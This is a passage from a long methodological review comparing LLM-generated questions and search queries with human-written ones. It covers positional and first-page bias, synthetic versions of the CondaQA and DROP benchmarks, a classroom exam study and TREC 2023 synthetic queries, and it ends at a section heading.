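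Zhang and colleagues contrast the even spread with a positional bias that others found in question answering. The study they cite, *Where is the answer?* (2024), tested a different ability. It fine-tuned models on documents and then tested whether they could answer questions about facts at different positions in those documents. A model could easily have trouble recalling the end of a document it was trained on and still write questions about the end of a paragraph in its prompt.

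### One question about a research paper

A model has far more choice about what to ask when given a research paper than when given a 140-word paragraph, and with papers the models differ widely. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and asked for one question that a peer reviewer might raise. They compared the results with questions from the reviews that ICLR publishes.

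Their measure, "First Page Bias", is the percentage of a question's words that also occur on the paper's first page, not counting common words such as "the".

| Writer | Words also on the first page |
|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% |
| Human reviewers | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.1% |
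| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.0% |

Questions from Qwen2.5-32B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shared about twice as many words with the paper's first page as the reviewers' questions did. Questions from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 shared fewer words than the reviewers' did, and those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shared about as many. Sharma and colleagues interpret little overlap as a sign that a question engages with the whole paper.

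However, the score measures shared vocabulary, not where the evidence is. Suppose a paper introduces a method called FastNet, and someone asks, "Why does FastNet lose accuracy on long sequences?" If the abstract contains "FastNet", "accuracy" and "sequences", three of the question's five content words are on the first page, and the question scores 60%. The experiment it is about could still be on page eight. A question can also get a low score because it paraphrases the first page, or because it contains many words that aren't in the paper.

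Length could also affect the measure. A short question may contain little more than the paper's main terms, which are usually in the abstract, while a longer one has room for details from later sections. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the shortest questions of the systems whose lengths Sharma and colleagues compared, and had the highest overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the longest and had low overlap. But o3's questions were close to the human ones in length, so length doesn't explain its low overlap. The human questions varied most in length, as in the Wikipedia comparison.

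Models' questions were also rated lower than reviewers' questions, even when their overlap was low. Four experts scored the questions without knowing who had written them. A question could earn one point for taking real thought to answer, one for citing specific evidence and one for being grounded in the paper's content. Human questions averaged 1.57 out of 3, compared with 0.80 for o3, 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-32B.

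This human baseline is unusually strong because the researchers kept only about 15,500 of about 151,000 reviewer questions, discarding short, vague, generic and repetitive ones. The models had only one attempt per paper, so the comparison is between a model's typical question and a carefully selected human one. The task also differs from those in the rest of this literature, because reviewers ask about something the paper leaves open, while a test question must be answerable from its evidence text.

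### Twenty security questions about a document

Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, measured more directly which parts of a document the questions came from. They were designing a login system in which an LLM reads a document about a user and writes security questions that only that user should be able to answer. If most questions came from the beginning of the document, an attacker would have less to find out.

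ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.3 were asked for 20 questions on each of three documents. Each document was then divided into four parts with equal numbers of words, and every question was assigned to the part it came from. Both models took disproportionately many questions from the beginning and end. By contrast, Llama 3.3's questions from Wikipedia paragraphs were evenly spread, with slightly fewer from the beginning and end.

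Each model wrote only 60 questions, so an even spread would put 15 in each quarter, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 9 to 21. Both models showed the same pattern, which is some reassurance, but they read the same three documents, and the pattern may come from the content of those documents. A personal profile might well begin with a date and place of birth and end with recent activity, both good material for security questions. A person might choose the same parts, but Chan and Chan did not ask people to write any questions.

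### Larger studies of generated questions

Larger studies also lack human writers, and they more often measure how much of a text the questions use than where in the text the evidence is. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3 models write questions and other requests about randomly sampled pieces of three text collections: a machine-learning paper, a set of long clinical records and a set of research papers. The models wrote about 4,000 items for the single paper and 65,000 for each of the other collections. The larger model then marked the passages that supported each item.

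The questions covered new text quickly at first, but later ones mostly reused passages from earlier ones. By the end, 93% to 94% of the single paper had served as evidence for at least one item, compared with only 76% to 86% of the clinical records, even after 65,000 items. Many passages were either never used or used five or more times.

Changing the prompt helped less than one might expect. The researchers used five kinds of prompt, including ones for factual questions, summaries and creative uses, and measured the overlap between each pair as the text that both prompts used divided by the text that either used. The average overlap was 0.55 to 0.68 on the single paper and 0.39 to 0.46 on the two larger collections. If the five prompts had used equal amounts of text, independently of one another, each would have had to use about 43% of the paper for them to cover 94% together, and any two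 would have overlapped by only about 0.27. So the prompts seem to draw on the same passages more often than they would by chance.

Layout is one reason why models ask about some passages more than others. Alimaskina and colleagues report that many questions come from areas with headings, lists, numbers or leftover formatting code, but this is weak evidence by itself because such features may be just as common in passages that the models ignored. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they picked an inconspicuous paragraph in each text and added a line above it that called it the most important passage. The share of questions that drew on the paragraph rose from 25% to 36%, although its content was unchanged. Models may therefore favour the start of a document because titles, abstracts and section headings are concentrated there, and not because of its position.

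In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined finished training data. They analysed 6,834 items sampled at random from seven public datasets of questions about long texts, most of which LLMs had written. They divided each document into chunks of up to 1,200 characters and had an LLM find the sentences that supported the answer. On average, these sentences came from only 12% of a document's chunks.

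This share falls as documents get longer. In their data, the number of chunks that supply evidence grows roughly with document length to the power of 0.15. A document ten times as long has only about 1.4 times as many of these chunks, so the share in use falls to about a seventh of what it was. This fits the Wikipedia result, where a question used fewer than two sentences but those made up more than a quarter of the paragraph. A question needs a few pieces of evidence, however long the text is. The figures don't show where in the text those pieces come from.

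### Why the spread is even in some studies and not in others

The three experiments on position or first-page wording differ in text length, number of questions per prompt, models, kind of question and method of measurement. No two of them differ in only one respect, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the effect, although some comparisons help.

The number of questions matters mainly relative to the length of the text. Four questions cover nearly all of a short paragraph, but a single question about a nine-page paper can come from whatever part is most prominent to the model. Even twenty questions may leave much of a long document uncovered, so the security result does not contradict this explanation.

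Alimaskina and colleagues inserted scraps of web-page code into texts from three collections and counted how many of the models' questions were about the code. Averaged across six models, the share was between 53% and 85%, depending on the collection. When they asked for four questions on different aspects of the text in a single request, the range fell to between 32% and 75%. The text and the total number of questions stayed the same, so the improvement came from asking for several different questions together. The test does not separate the effect of writing a list from the effect of the instruction to vary the questions.

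Chen and colleagues showed a model the full text of each long document and asked for five questions at once that relied on evidence "as different as possible". One question and its answer used about 10% of a document, while the questions on one document together used 52%, so their evidence barely overlapped. Five questions requested together can therefore cover much more of a document than one, even if each question is equally narrow.

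Text length probably has an effect of its own, but the evidence for it is weaker. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, warns that prompting a model with a whole document tends to produce questions about the opening pages. It gives no measurements, so the warning reflects developers' experience rather than an experimental result. Long texts also differ from paragraphs in structure. A research paper starts with an abstract that covers its main findings, so a model can write a reasonable question about almost any of those findings without using the later pages.

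Two studies of related tasks suggest that a model's freedom to choose what matters affects which parts of a document it draws on more than length alone does. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) had models cite the passages that supported their responses about long documents, and the locations of their citations mostly matched those of the correct evidence. The exception was GovReport, a set of government reports to be summarized, where all the models concentrated too much on the beginning. A specific question largely determines where the evidence is, but a summary leaves the model to decide what is important, as writing a question does. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) also found that models neglected the middle of documents when they picked evidence for summaries, and that GPT-4o mini took a particularly large amount from near the start.

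The choice of model clearly matters in the research-paper study, where overlap with the first page ranged from 17% to 55% across models given the same task. Some of the lowest values came from models that reason at length before they answer, but reasoning alone doesn't explain the differences, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45% without it and 47% with it. The choice of model also can't fully explain the conflict between studies. Llama 3.3 spread its questions evenly over Wikipedia paragraphs but not over the three personal documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an even spread on Wikipedia but a high overlap with the first page of research papers, although the two measures aren't equivalent. A direct test would give one model the same paragraphs, first separately and then joined into longer documents, and ask for one, four and twenty questions each time.

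Some developers avoid the problem by choosing which part of the document each question comes from. Chan and Chan split each document into sections and request the same number of questions from each. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) took its questions from selected chunks at known positions, to cover the beginning, middle and end of passages of 500 to 1,024 words. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers scored short sections of each document for quality, sampled four that scored well and showed the generator only those. The trained model then has to find the answer in the full document.

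With these methods, the position of the evidence in a document depends mostly on the developer's sampling rule, so it can't be used to infer much about the generator's own preferences. The generator can still choose what to use within each section, and the selection can add its own bias. For example, if a quality score ranks introductions above tables, the questions will be skewed towards introductions.

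## Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4: CondaQA and DROP

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested whether generated questions are easier or harder for other models than human-written ones, which the comparisons so far don't show. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks. They checked whether the new items were valid, meaning that they followed the rules of the original dataset, and then compared seven models' scores on the human and generated versions. Most of the generated items were valid, and most models scored higher on them than on the human-written items.

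### Negation, quantities and contrast sets

CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what follows from a negated statement. One of its Wikipedia passages describes a college song, written by a former president of the college, that "is rarely heard today". The reader has to decide whether his estate would be earning noticeable royalties from the song now if he had been able to copyright it. The answer is no, but a model can't find it by matching words because the passage doesn't contain the word "royalties".

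DROP tests reasoning about quantities. One passage lists auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat, and the question asks how many more dollars a painting sold for in 2007 than in 2008. A model has to find both prices, $14.6 million and $13,522,500, and subtract.

Both benchmarks have contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items that don't all have the same answer. For CondaQA, workers rewrote each passage in three ways and answered the same questions about every version. A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, so the song is "seldom" heard. A scope edit changes what the negation applies to, so the song is popular now but was rarely heard in the composer's time. An affirmative edit removes the negation, so the song has been in use ever since. The answer to the question about royalties is no for the original and the paraphrase, but should be yes for the other two. Another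 team added several kinds of edit to DROP. Gill and colleagues mainly used compositional edits, which add a step to the question, such as comparing the 2016 price with the 2007 and 2008 prices combined.

Researchers score these groups by consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets every item right. A model that always answers "no" would get half of the royalty items right but earn no credit for the group. People reach 91.9% accuracy and 81.6% consistency on CondaQA.

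CondaQA's writers had far more support than most crowdworkers. For *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) recruited 36 workers who had passed a test on the instructions, gave them personal feedback in more than 15 rounds over about seven months, and paid bonuses of $10 to $15 for creative questions. This makes CondaQA a stronger human baseline than SQuAD, whose workers had only a few minutes per paragraph.

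### Writing eight questions and keeping one

Gill and colleagues began by giving GPT-4-Turbo the instructions written for human workers. One author checked 16 questions from each promising prompt and found that, with these instructions, at most 25% of the CondaQA questions and 62.5% of the DROP questions were valid. They then wrote prompts that split the task into steps. For CondaQA, the model had to identify what the passage negated, undo the negation and consider what followed from it before writing a question.

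Filtering helped more. GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, further LLM calls checked them against the rules, and the team kept the first question that passed every check. This raised validity on CondaQA from 37.5% to 68.7%, and an extra filter against questions that restated the negation raised it to 81.2%. Adding examples of different types of reasoning raised validity on DROP from 43.8% to 75% but lowered it to 37.5% on CondaQA, where the team dropped the examples. A last DROP filter removed questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport, and all 16 questions in the next sample were valid.

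In larger samples, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 DROP questions were valid. Some decline was likely, because the prompt chosen for the best result on only 16 questions may have done well partly by chance. A prompt that produces valid questions 88.7% of the time would still produce 16 valid questions out of 16 in about 15% of samples.

Acceptance rates varied more for edits than for questions. The author accepted 98.2% of affirmative edits and 96.5% of paraphrases, but only 65% of compositional edits. The first version of the prompt for scope edits produced no valid edits, but after ten versions the rate reached 88.6%. The edits improved when the model first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then changed the sentence so that the answer changed.

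These rates depend on one person's judgment. In a later study, outside researchers accepted 64.5% of a sample of generated CondaQA questions, while the author accepted 77.4% of the same sample.

### Researchers had no clear preference

For that study, Gill and colleagues recruited 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing and showed them human and generated items side by side, in random order. The participants judged whether each item was valid and which of the two better fit the dataset's specification. They accepted slightly more of the generated questions than of the human ones, both for CondaQA (64.5% vs. 58.1%) and for DROP (81.2% vs. 78.1%).

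The results are fairly close to a tie, although Gill and colleagues conclude that participants generally preferred the generated edits. Generated CondaQA questions won 11 comparisons (35.5%) and lost 10 (32.3%). Generated scope edits won 12 and lost 11, and generated paraphrases won 10 and lost 6. For DROP's compositional edits, the human versions won 11 and lost 6.

Among the cases where both the author and the participant considered the generated item valid, generated CondaQA questions won 53.3% and lost 20%. The preference looks clearer here than in the first set of figures, but this restriction removes weak generated items and leaves weak human ones in, so it would favour the generated side even if the two were equally good.

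Gill and colleagues suspect that the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the rules more literally, whereas human writers interpreted the rules more freely and sometimes added flourishes. They also warn that researchers who inspect generated data may not notice what it lacks. They may be right, but the participants judged only how well the items fitted the rules, so we don't know whether they could have told which questions were harder.

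### Most models scored higher on the generated versions

One author selected the valid generated items, and online workers answered them. Gill and colleagues kept an item if two of three workers agreed on the answer. For CondaQA, this left 59 questions about the original passages and 44 complete groups of four. For DROP, it left 66 questions and 50 pairs of a question and its compositional edit. The human-written CondaQA questions came from the same passages. For DROP, the team used human-written questions for which people had already written compositional edits.

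Each model took each test five times. The table gives the average scores in percent, with the score on human-written items first in each pair. F1 again measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA group consistency | DROP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 73.9 → 79.7 | 40.5 → 44.5 | 61.7 → 83.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 70.5 → 78.3 | 32.6 → 50.9 | 62.8 → 83.9 |
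| o3-mini (January 2025) | 68.5 → 83.4 | 40.5 → 47.3 | 75.2 → 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 67.5 → 80.3 | 41.9 → 44.1 | 73.2 → 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 70.2 → 81.7 | 54.0 → 39.5 | 71.9 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 81.4 → 81.4 | 53.0 → 40.9 | 52.8 → 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 69.5 → 78.3 | 40.9 → 44.5 | 57.1 → 77.9 |

Models gained an average of about 9 points in CondaQA accuracy and 20 points in DROP F1 on the generated questions. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote those questions, gained slightly less than average on CondaQA and slightly more on DROP, so the advantage doesn't depend on a model having written the questions itself.

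Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were exceptions on CondaQA. Llama's accuracy was 81.4% (48 of 59 questions) on both versions, but its consistency was 12 points lower on the generated groups. Gemini's accuracy rose, but its consistency fell by more than 14 points. Both models had particular trouble with the passages from which GPT-4-Turbo had removed the negation. Gill and colleagues examined the models' answers and found no pattern that would explain this.

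The newest of these models is from August 2025. The scores don't show whether the gap would be as large for the strongest models of late 2026, which may answer nearly every question in both versions correctly.

### The order changed on CondaQA and held on DROP

Gill and colleagues report that the generated version of CondaQA did not preserve the ranking of the models. Their accuracy scores show by how much:

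| Model | Rank on human items | Rank on generated items | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 6.5 | 12.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 tie for last place on the generated items. The two columns of ranks correlate at ρ = −0.18. On DROP F1, only Claude and Gemini swap ranks, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/336 = 0.96.

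The samples are too small to conclude that a generated test works for ranking models on quantities but not on negation. On the generated CondaQA questions, first and last place differ by 5.1 points, or three questions out of 59. A score near 80% has a standard error of about five points from the choice of questions alone. On the human questions, all the models except Llama are within 6.4 points of each other, or about four questions. A different sample of passages could easily have produced a different order on either version.

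The comparison also includes only seven models, so a coefficient of −0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.7. The models probably kept their order on DROP because their scores were much further apart there, ranging from 52.8 to 75.2 on the human-written items. Gill and colleagues report small margins of error, but these cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

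When models are ranked by consistency on CondaQA, the generated version almost exactly reverses their order (ρ = −0.97), moving GPT-4o from last to first and Gemini from first to last. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would rarely produce such an extreme value, so this result is harder to dismiss as chance. But first and last place on the generated version differ by only about five groups out of 44, and this is the most extreme of five CondaQA measures. The other four have coefficients between −0.45 and 0.45. It would take several hundred groups to tell whether the reversal is real, and some other generated benchmarks have kept models in the same order as human-written ones.

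### Selection explains more of the DROP gap than the CondaQA gap

The generated items may have been easier because of how the team selected them. Requiring two of three people to agree on an answer tends to remove vague questions, which models often get wrong. Suppose a model would score 80% on questions with clear answers. If a tenth of the questions in a human set had disputed answers and the model missed all of them, it would score only 72% on that set, even if the remaining questions were equally hard.

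For example, one DROP passage used by Gill and colleagues is a football report, about which a human writer asked, "How many yards did Rivers complete?" The report mentions three passes by Rivers, the quarterback, all for touchdowns, but he presumably completed others. GPT-4-Turbo asked for the total distance of all field goals by a named kicker, which makes clear what to add up.

The human DROP sample was also unusually hard. GPT-4o's score of 62.8 was so low that Gill and colleagues checked their setup by running the model on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set. It scored 83.1 on those and 83.9 on the generated questions, so for GPT-4o the 21-point gap in the table nearly disappears when the generated questions are compared with ordinary DROP questions.

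Two other models show the same tendency. On the larger set of original questions behind DROP's contrast set, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 3.3 scored 70.9. Measured against those scores, o3-mini's advantage on the generated questions is 8.4 points instead of 17.5, and Llama's is 4.2 instead of 22.3.

Gill and colleagues could not explain why the sample was so hard. One possible cause they considered was numerical answers, which F1 marks as simply right or wrong. These make up 77% of the sample, compared with 61.6% of the full test set. But they also make up 96.6% of the generated set, so they can't be the whole reason. The high share in the generated set also means that its questions may still be somewhat easier than human questions of the same type. If numerical answers are harder to get right, a set made up almost entirely of them should produce lower scores than ordinary DROP, but GPT-4o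 did not score lower on it.

DROP's original writers also had to write questions that BiDAF, a reading model from 2017, could not answer. Gill and colleagues left out this requirement for GPT-4-Turbo because writing questions against a particular model can make them unnatural. The requirement may explain some of the difficulty of the human questions, though it's unclear how hard questions that BiDAF could not answer still are for a model from 2025.

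Selection is a weaker explanation for CondaQA, where the human questions went through a stricter check than the generated ones. Ravichander and colleagues had five people answer each question in the development and test sets. They kept the questions on which at least four people agreed, plus some "don't know" questions that they verified by hand. The generated questions needed agreement from only two of three people, which is guaranteed when the only possible answers are yes and no.

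The human CondaQA sample also appears to be typical. o3-mini scored 68.5% on the sample and 72.4% on the full development set, while Llama scored 81.4% and 78.8%. Even compared with the full set, o3-mini did 11 points better on the generated questions. The CondaQA gap is smaller than the DROP gap, but it is better evidence that generated questions can be easier.

Part of that ease may come from the filters used during writing. An LLM did the checking, so a question survived only if a model could recognize that it was about an implication of the negation. Questions with a subtle connection to the negation might have been rejected. Gill and colleagues raise a related possibility, that splitting the task into checked steps made the questions more valid but less difficult. They did not test this. One test would be to have people pick out the valid questions among those the filters rejected, then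 compare models' scores on them with their scores on the questions that passed.

Memorization would instead make the gap look smaller. Both human benchmarks were public before these models came out, so the models may have seen the questions during training, which would raise their scores on the human versions. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have copied few of the human questions when writing its own. None of 50 generated CondaQA questions paraphrased a human question about the same passage, but 9 of 50 DROP questions did. Some DROP passages have as many as 70 human questions, so a few matches could be coincidence.

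### Human CondaQA questions were longer

Ashok and May found that GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions than people did. On CondaQA, the human questions were longer, averaging 27.2 words compared with 18.4 for the generated ones. More than 20 words appeared in 68% of the human questions and 26% of the generated ones.

The human questions are unusually long. GPT-4-Turbo's average length is close to that of the questions most newer models wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs when Zhang and colleagues gave them a one-line prompt. CondaQA's workers had to ask about implications, which often means inventing a situation. One question describes a shopper who wants the eye-health benefits of certain nutrients and asks whether that person should choose palm oil by its colour or by the slogans on the label. A scenario like this takes more than eight words to set up. The bonuses for creativity may also have encouraged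 longer questions.

The prompt and filters probably kept the generated questions short. GPT-4-Turbo could not restate the negation, which would have added words, and nothing in the procedure encouraged elaborate scenarios. Gill and colleagues did not compare lengths with and without the filters, so we don't know how large this effect was. Whether generated questions are longer or shorter than human ones depends on what the human writers were asked to do.

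Length might also help explain why the human questions were harder. Ravichander and colleagues found that UnifiedQA-v2-Large, a question-answering model from 2022, did worse on longer CondaQA questions, while people could still answer them reliably. But this result comes from one older model, and long questions may be hard because of their scenarios rather than their word count. DROP offers some evidence against this explanation, since the human question is shorter in all three pairs that Gill and colleagues print. A fairer test for CondaQA would compare models' scores on human and generated questions of the same length.

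### Students found ChatGPT's exam questions harder

All of these difficulty results are for language models. Gill and colleagues did not measure whether people also found the generated questions easier. A small classroom experiment with a different kind of question suggests the opposite. Witsken, Crk and Gultepe (2025), in *LLMs in the Classroom*, used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to write multiple-choice questions for a third-year university course on operating systems. Of the instructor's 32 quiz and exam questions, 24 had a ChatGPT counterpart on the same topic, and the course software randomly gave each student one or the other.

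The instructor worked through every ChatGPT question and accepted it only if it was clear, had exactly one correct answer and seemed to need about as much effort as the original. When a question failed, the instructor started a new conversation with the same prompt. Most questions failed, and for five topics ChatGPT produced no acceptable question after many attempts. The accepted questions had therefore also been strictly selected for validity, but students still averaged only 0.74 on them, compared with 0.83 on the instructor's questions.

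ChatGPT's questions were also closer to the course textbook than the instructor's were. Witsken and colleagues measured this with SBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, ChatGPT's questions averaged 0.21 and the instructor's 0.14. ChatGPT's prompt did not include the textbook, but the book is widely available online and was probably in its training data. The scores reflect similar content as well as wording, so they don't directly measure extractiveness.

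Witsken and colleagues suggest that questions resembling the textbook weren't easier because many students had not read it and relied on lecture notes, or because students had become used to the instructor's way of asking questions. Closeness to the textbook doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in errors. Among questions with a textbook similarity of 0.242 or less, students still made more errors on ChatGPT's (30%) than on the instructor's (23%).

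Question length is another possible reason, although Witsken and colleagues don't report it. The one accepted ChatGPT question they print has more than 100 words, and several of them repeat that the root directory is already in memory. Students had five minutes per quiz question.

The evidence for the score difference is weaker than it looks, because the 714 recorded answers came from only 23 students, after two were excluded, and the statistical test treated each answer as independent. The average for the instructor's questions also includes eight that had no ChatGPT counterpart, which account for about 40% of the answers to human-written questions. If those eight were easier than the rest, they would widen the gap. Students would have to average about 96% on them to account for all of it, which seems high but not impossible for a few quiz questions. Comparing only the 24 matched pairs would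 show whether the gap remains without them.

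## Search queries: generated ones against those people write

In the comparisons so far, the model answering each question also received the passage it was based on. A search system has to find that passage first, sometimes among millions. Search engines also log what people type when they want to know something, which provides a human baseline that most other tasks lack.

### How a search test collection works

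A search test collection has a fixed set of passages, a list of queries and relevance judgments, which record how well a passage answers a query. The US standards institute NIST builds such collections for TREC, a yearly evaluation in which research groups run their search systems on the same passages and queries. The Deep Learning track of TREC 2023 used 138 million passages from the web, far too many to judge for every query, so NIST's assessors judged only a pool of the top ten results from each system. They gave a 3 to a passage that was devoted to the query and contained the exact answer, a 2 to one with a less clear answer, a 1 to a related one that didn't answer the query, and a 0 to an irrelevant one. Passages outside the pool normally count as irrelevant.

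The usual score is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for placing good passages near the top. If *gᵢ* is the grade of the passage in position *i*, and only the first *k* results count,

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

Suppose a query has three relevant passages, graded 3, 2 and 1, and only the first three results count. A system returns the passage graded 2, then an irrelevant one, then the passage graded 3. Its DCG is 2 + 0 + 3/2 = 3.5. The best possible order would give 4.76, so the NDCG is 3.5/4.76 = 0.735. A more lenient assessor who gave the irrelevant passage a 1 would raise the NDCG to 0.868, although the results are the same.

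### Queries from GPT-4 and T5

The human queries in the 2023 track came from users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A filter had kept only queries that a short passage seemed able to answer, which excluded searches for a particular website, a recipe or something to buy. The queries therefore don't represent all search traffic.

*Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers created the synthetic queries. They started with 1,000 random passages, had GPT-4 rate each from 0 to 100 for whether it made sense on its own, and dropped those below 50. The filter was imperfect, as GPT-4 gave a 90 to a bare list of people with the surname Stein.

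Two generators then wrote queries from the remaining passages. One was a version of T5, an older and much smaller language model, that had learned from human search queries. It wrote 100 queries per passage, and the organizers chose among them so that the sample matched an earlier set of human queries in length and in the number of words shared with the passage. GPT-4 wrote one query per passage, with no such matching. Its prompt asked for a query that a user would type to reach the passage, and told it to consider whether only this passage could answer the query. (Other tools steer generated queries towards real ones with human-written examples, as *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) does for scientific papers.)

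The assessors rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages:

| | Human | T5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries given to assessors | 147 | 48 | 49 |
| Queries kept | 51 (35%) | 13 (27%) | 18 (37%) |
| Mean length in words | 5.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Passages per query with a grade of 1 or more | 120 | 72 | 78 |

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) analysed these 82 queries in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* and report that the synthetic queries were longer than the human ones. The synthetic queries together average 8.6 words, but GPT-4's account for the whole difference. T5's are as short as people's because the organizers selected them that way. The extra length of GPT-4's queries may also come partly from its prompt, since a query that only one passage can answer has to be specific.

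### Length does not explain the higher scores

Search systems scored higher on the synthetic queries than on the human ones. To separate the possible causes, Rahmani and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much a score changes with one feature when the other features in the model stay the same. They gave each search system its own baseline so that a strong system's high scores would not be mistaken for an effect of the queries. The data were 5,740 scores from 35 systems on 82 queries, with each system scored on each query once using human relevance judgments and once using GPT-4's.

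When people judged relevance, search systems scored 0.059 higher in NDCG on queries written by GPT-4 than on queries written by people. Each additional word in a query lowered the score by 0.004, and GPT-4's queries were about five words longer, which would lower their score by about 0.02. Length therefore can't explain the advantage, which would have been slightly larger if the queries had been equally long.

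Later TREC queries also suggest that longer queries are not necessarily easier for search systems. In *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026) had LLMs turn clusters of short queries into 105 requests of two or three sentences for the 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Search systems did worse on these than on short keyword queries. The LLMs worked from other queries, not from a passage known to contain the answer.

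Copying from the passage could also have raised the scores, but the regression has no measure of shared wording, so it can't test this.

The effect of GPT-4's authorship is also less certain than the regression suggests, partly because the comparison group contains both human and T5 queries. Craswell and colleagues found that T5's queries were harder than the human ones for every type of system, while Rahmani and colleagues, using the same collection, describe both kinds of synthetic query as easier. If T5's queries were harder, they would make GPT-4's look easier by comparison. T5 wrote 13 of the 64 queries in the comparison group, so if systems scored 0.10 lower on them than on human queries, about 0.02 of the 0.059 would come from T5.

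Second, the statistical model includes a baseline for each system but not for each query. An unusually easy query raises the scores of all 35 systems, yet the model treats those scores as independent evidence about GPT-4's writing. The reported standard error of 0.013 is therefore probably too small. If average scores varied between queries with a standard deviation of 0.2, comparing 18 queries with 64 would give a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the effect.

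### GPT-4 as a judge raises scores more than GPT-4 as a writer

The coefficient for GPT-4's relevance judgments was +0.207, three and a half times the coefficient for its queries. GPT-4 graded passages about 0.28 points higher than the assessors did on the four-point scale. It was especially likely to call an irrelevant passage related, which raises NDCG as in the example above.

In the statistical model, GPT-4's leniency varies with the length of the query and of the passages, among other things, and 0.207 is the increase when all of those are zero. Unless Rahmani and colleagues centred these variables first, that figure describes a query with no words. The direction of the effect is clear, but the average increase could be considerably larger or smaller than 0.207.

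When GPT-4 also judged the passages, the advantage of its queries on this measure shrank by 0.040, to 0.019, so by this measure it did not favor its own queries. On mean average precision, another search score, the advantage grew.

### Does a generator favour its own family?

Rahmani and colleagues see a tendency for synthetic tests to unfairly favor search systems built on the model that wrote them. When they plotted each system's score on human queries against its score on synthetic ones, systems based on GPT gained from GPT-4's queries and judgments.

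Craswell and colleagues looked at the same systems and found only that GPT-4's queries slightly overestimated the performance of the GPT-based ones. They did not consider this clear evidence of bias. An earlier analysis, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion.

The regression doesn't settle the question, because it has no term for GPT-based systems on GPT-4's queries. It does show a small advantage for GPT-based systems on mean average precision (+0.032) when GPT-4 is the judge, but no clear one on NDCG. A small advantage for systems from the same model family as the judge or query writer therefore seems plausible, but the evidence is stronger for judgments than for queries. All 35 systems also came from five research groups, so an apparent effect of model family could be due to one group's design.

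### The order of the systems mostly held

These papers use Kendall's τ (tau) to compare the system rankings produced by human and synthetic queries. τ is the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It tends to be lower than Spearman's ρ for the same two rankings, so values of the two coefficients can't be compared directly.

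Craswell and colleagues report τ = 0.85 between the system rankings from human and synthetic queries, which means that about 45 of the 595 pairs among the 35 systems changed order. The 2024 analysis used 31 systems and found τ = 0.82 with human judgments and 0.86 when GPT-4 supplied the judgments as well. So GPT-4's generous grading raised the scores much more than it changed the order of the systems.

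The correlation between the rankings dropped to 0.16 when the researchers counted only the passage each synthetic query was generated from as relevant. This means that about 42% of the pairs of systems changed order, close to the 50% expected by chance. This method needs no assessors, but it gives a system no credit for putting another good passage first, and the synthetic queries had more than 70 passages each that were at least related.

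These correlations come from 31 synthetic queries in one collection, 18 written by one model and 13 by another. Both models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 was given only one prompt. A different sample of the same size could produce a noticeably different ranking.

### When people and models start from the same description

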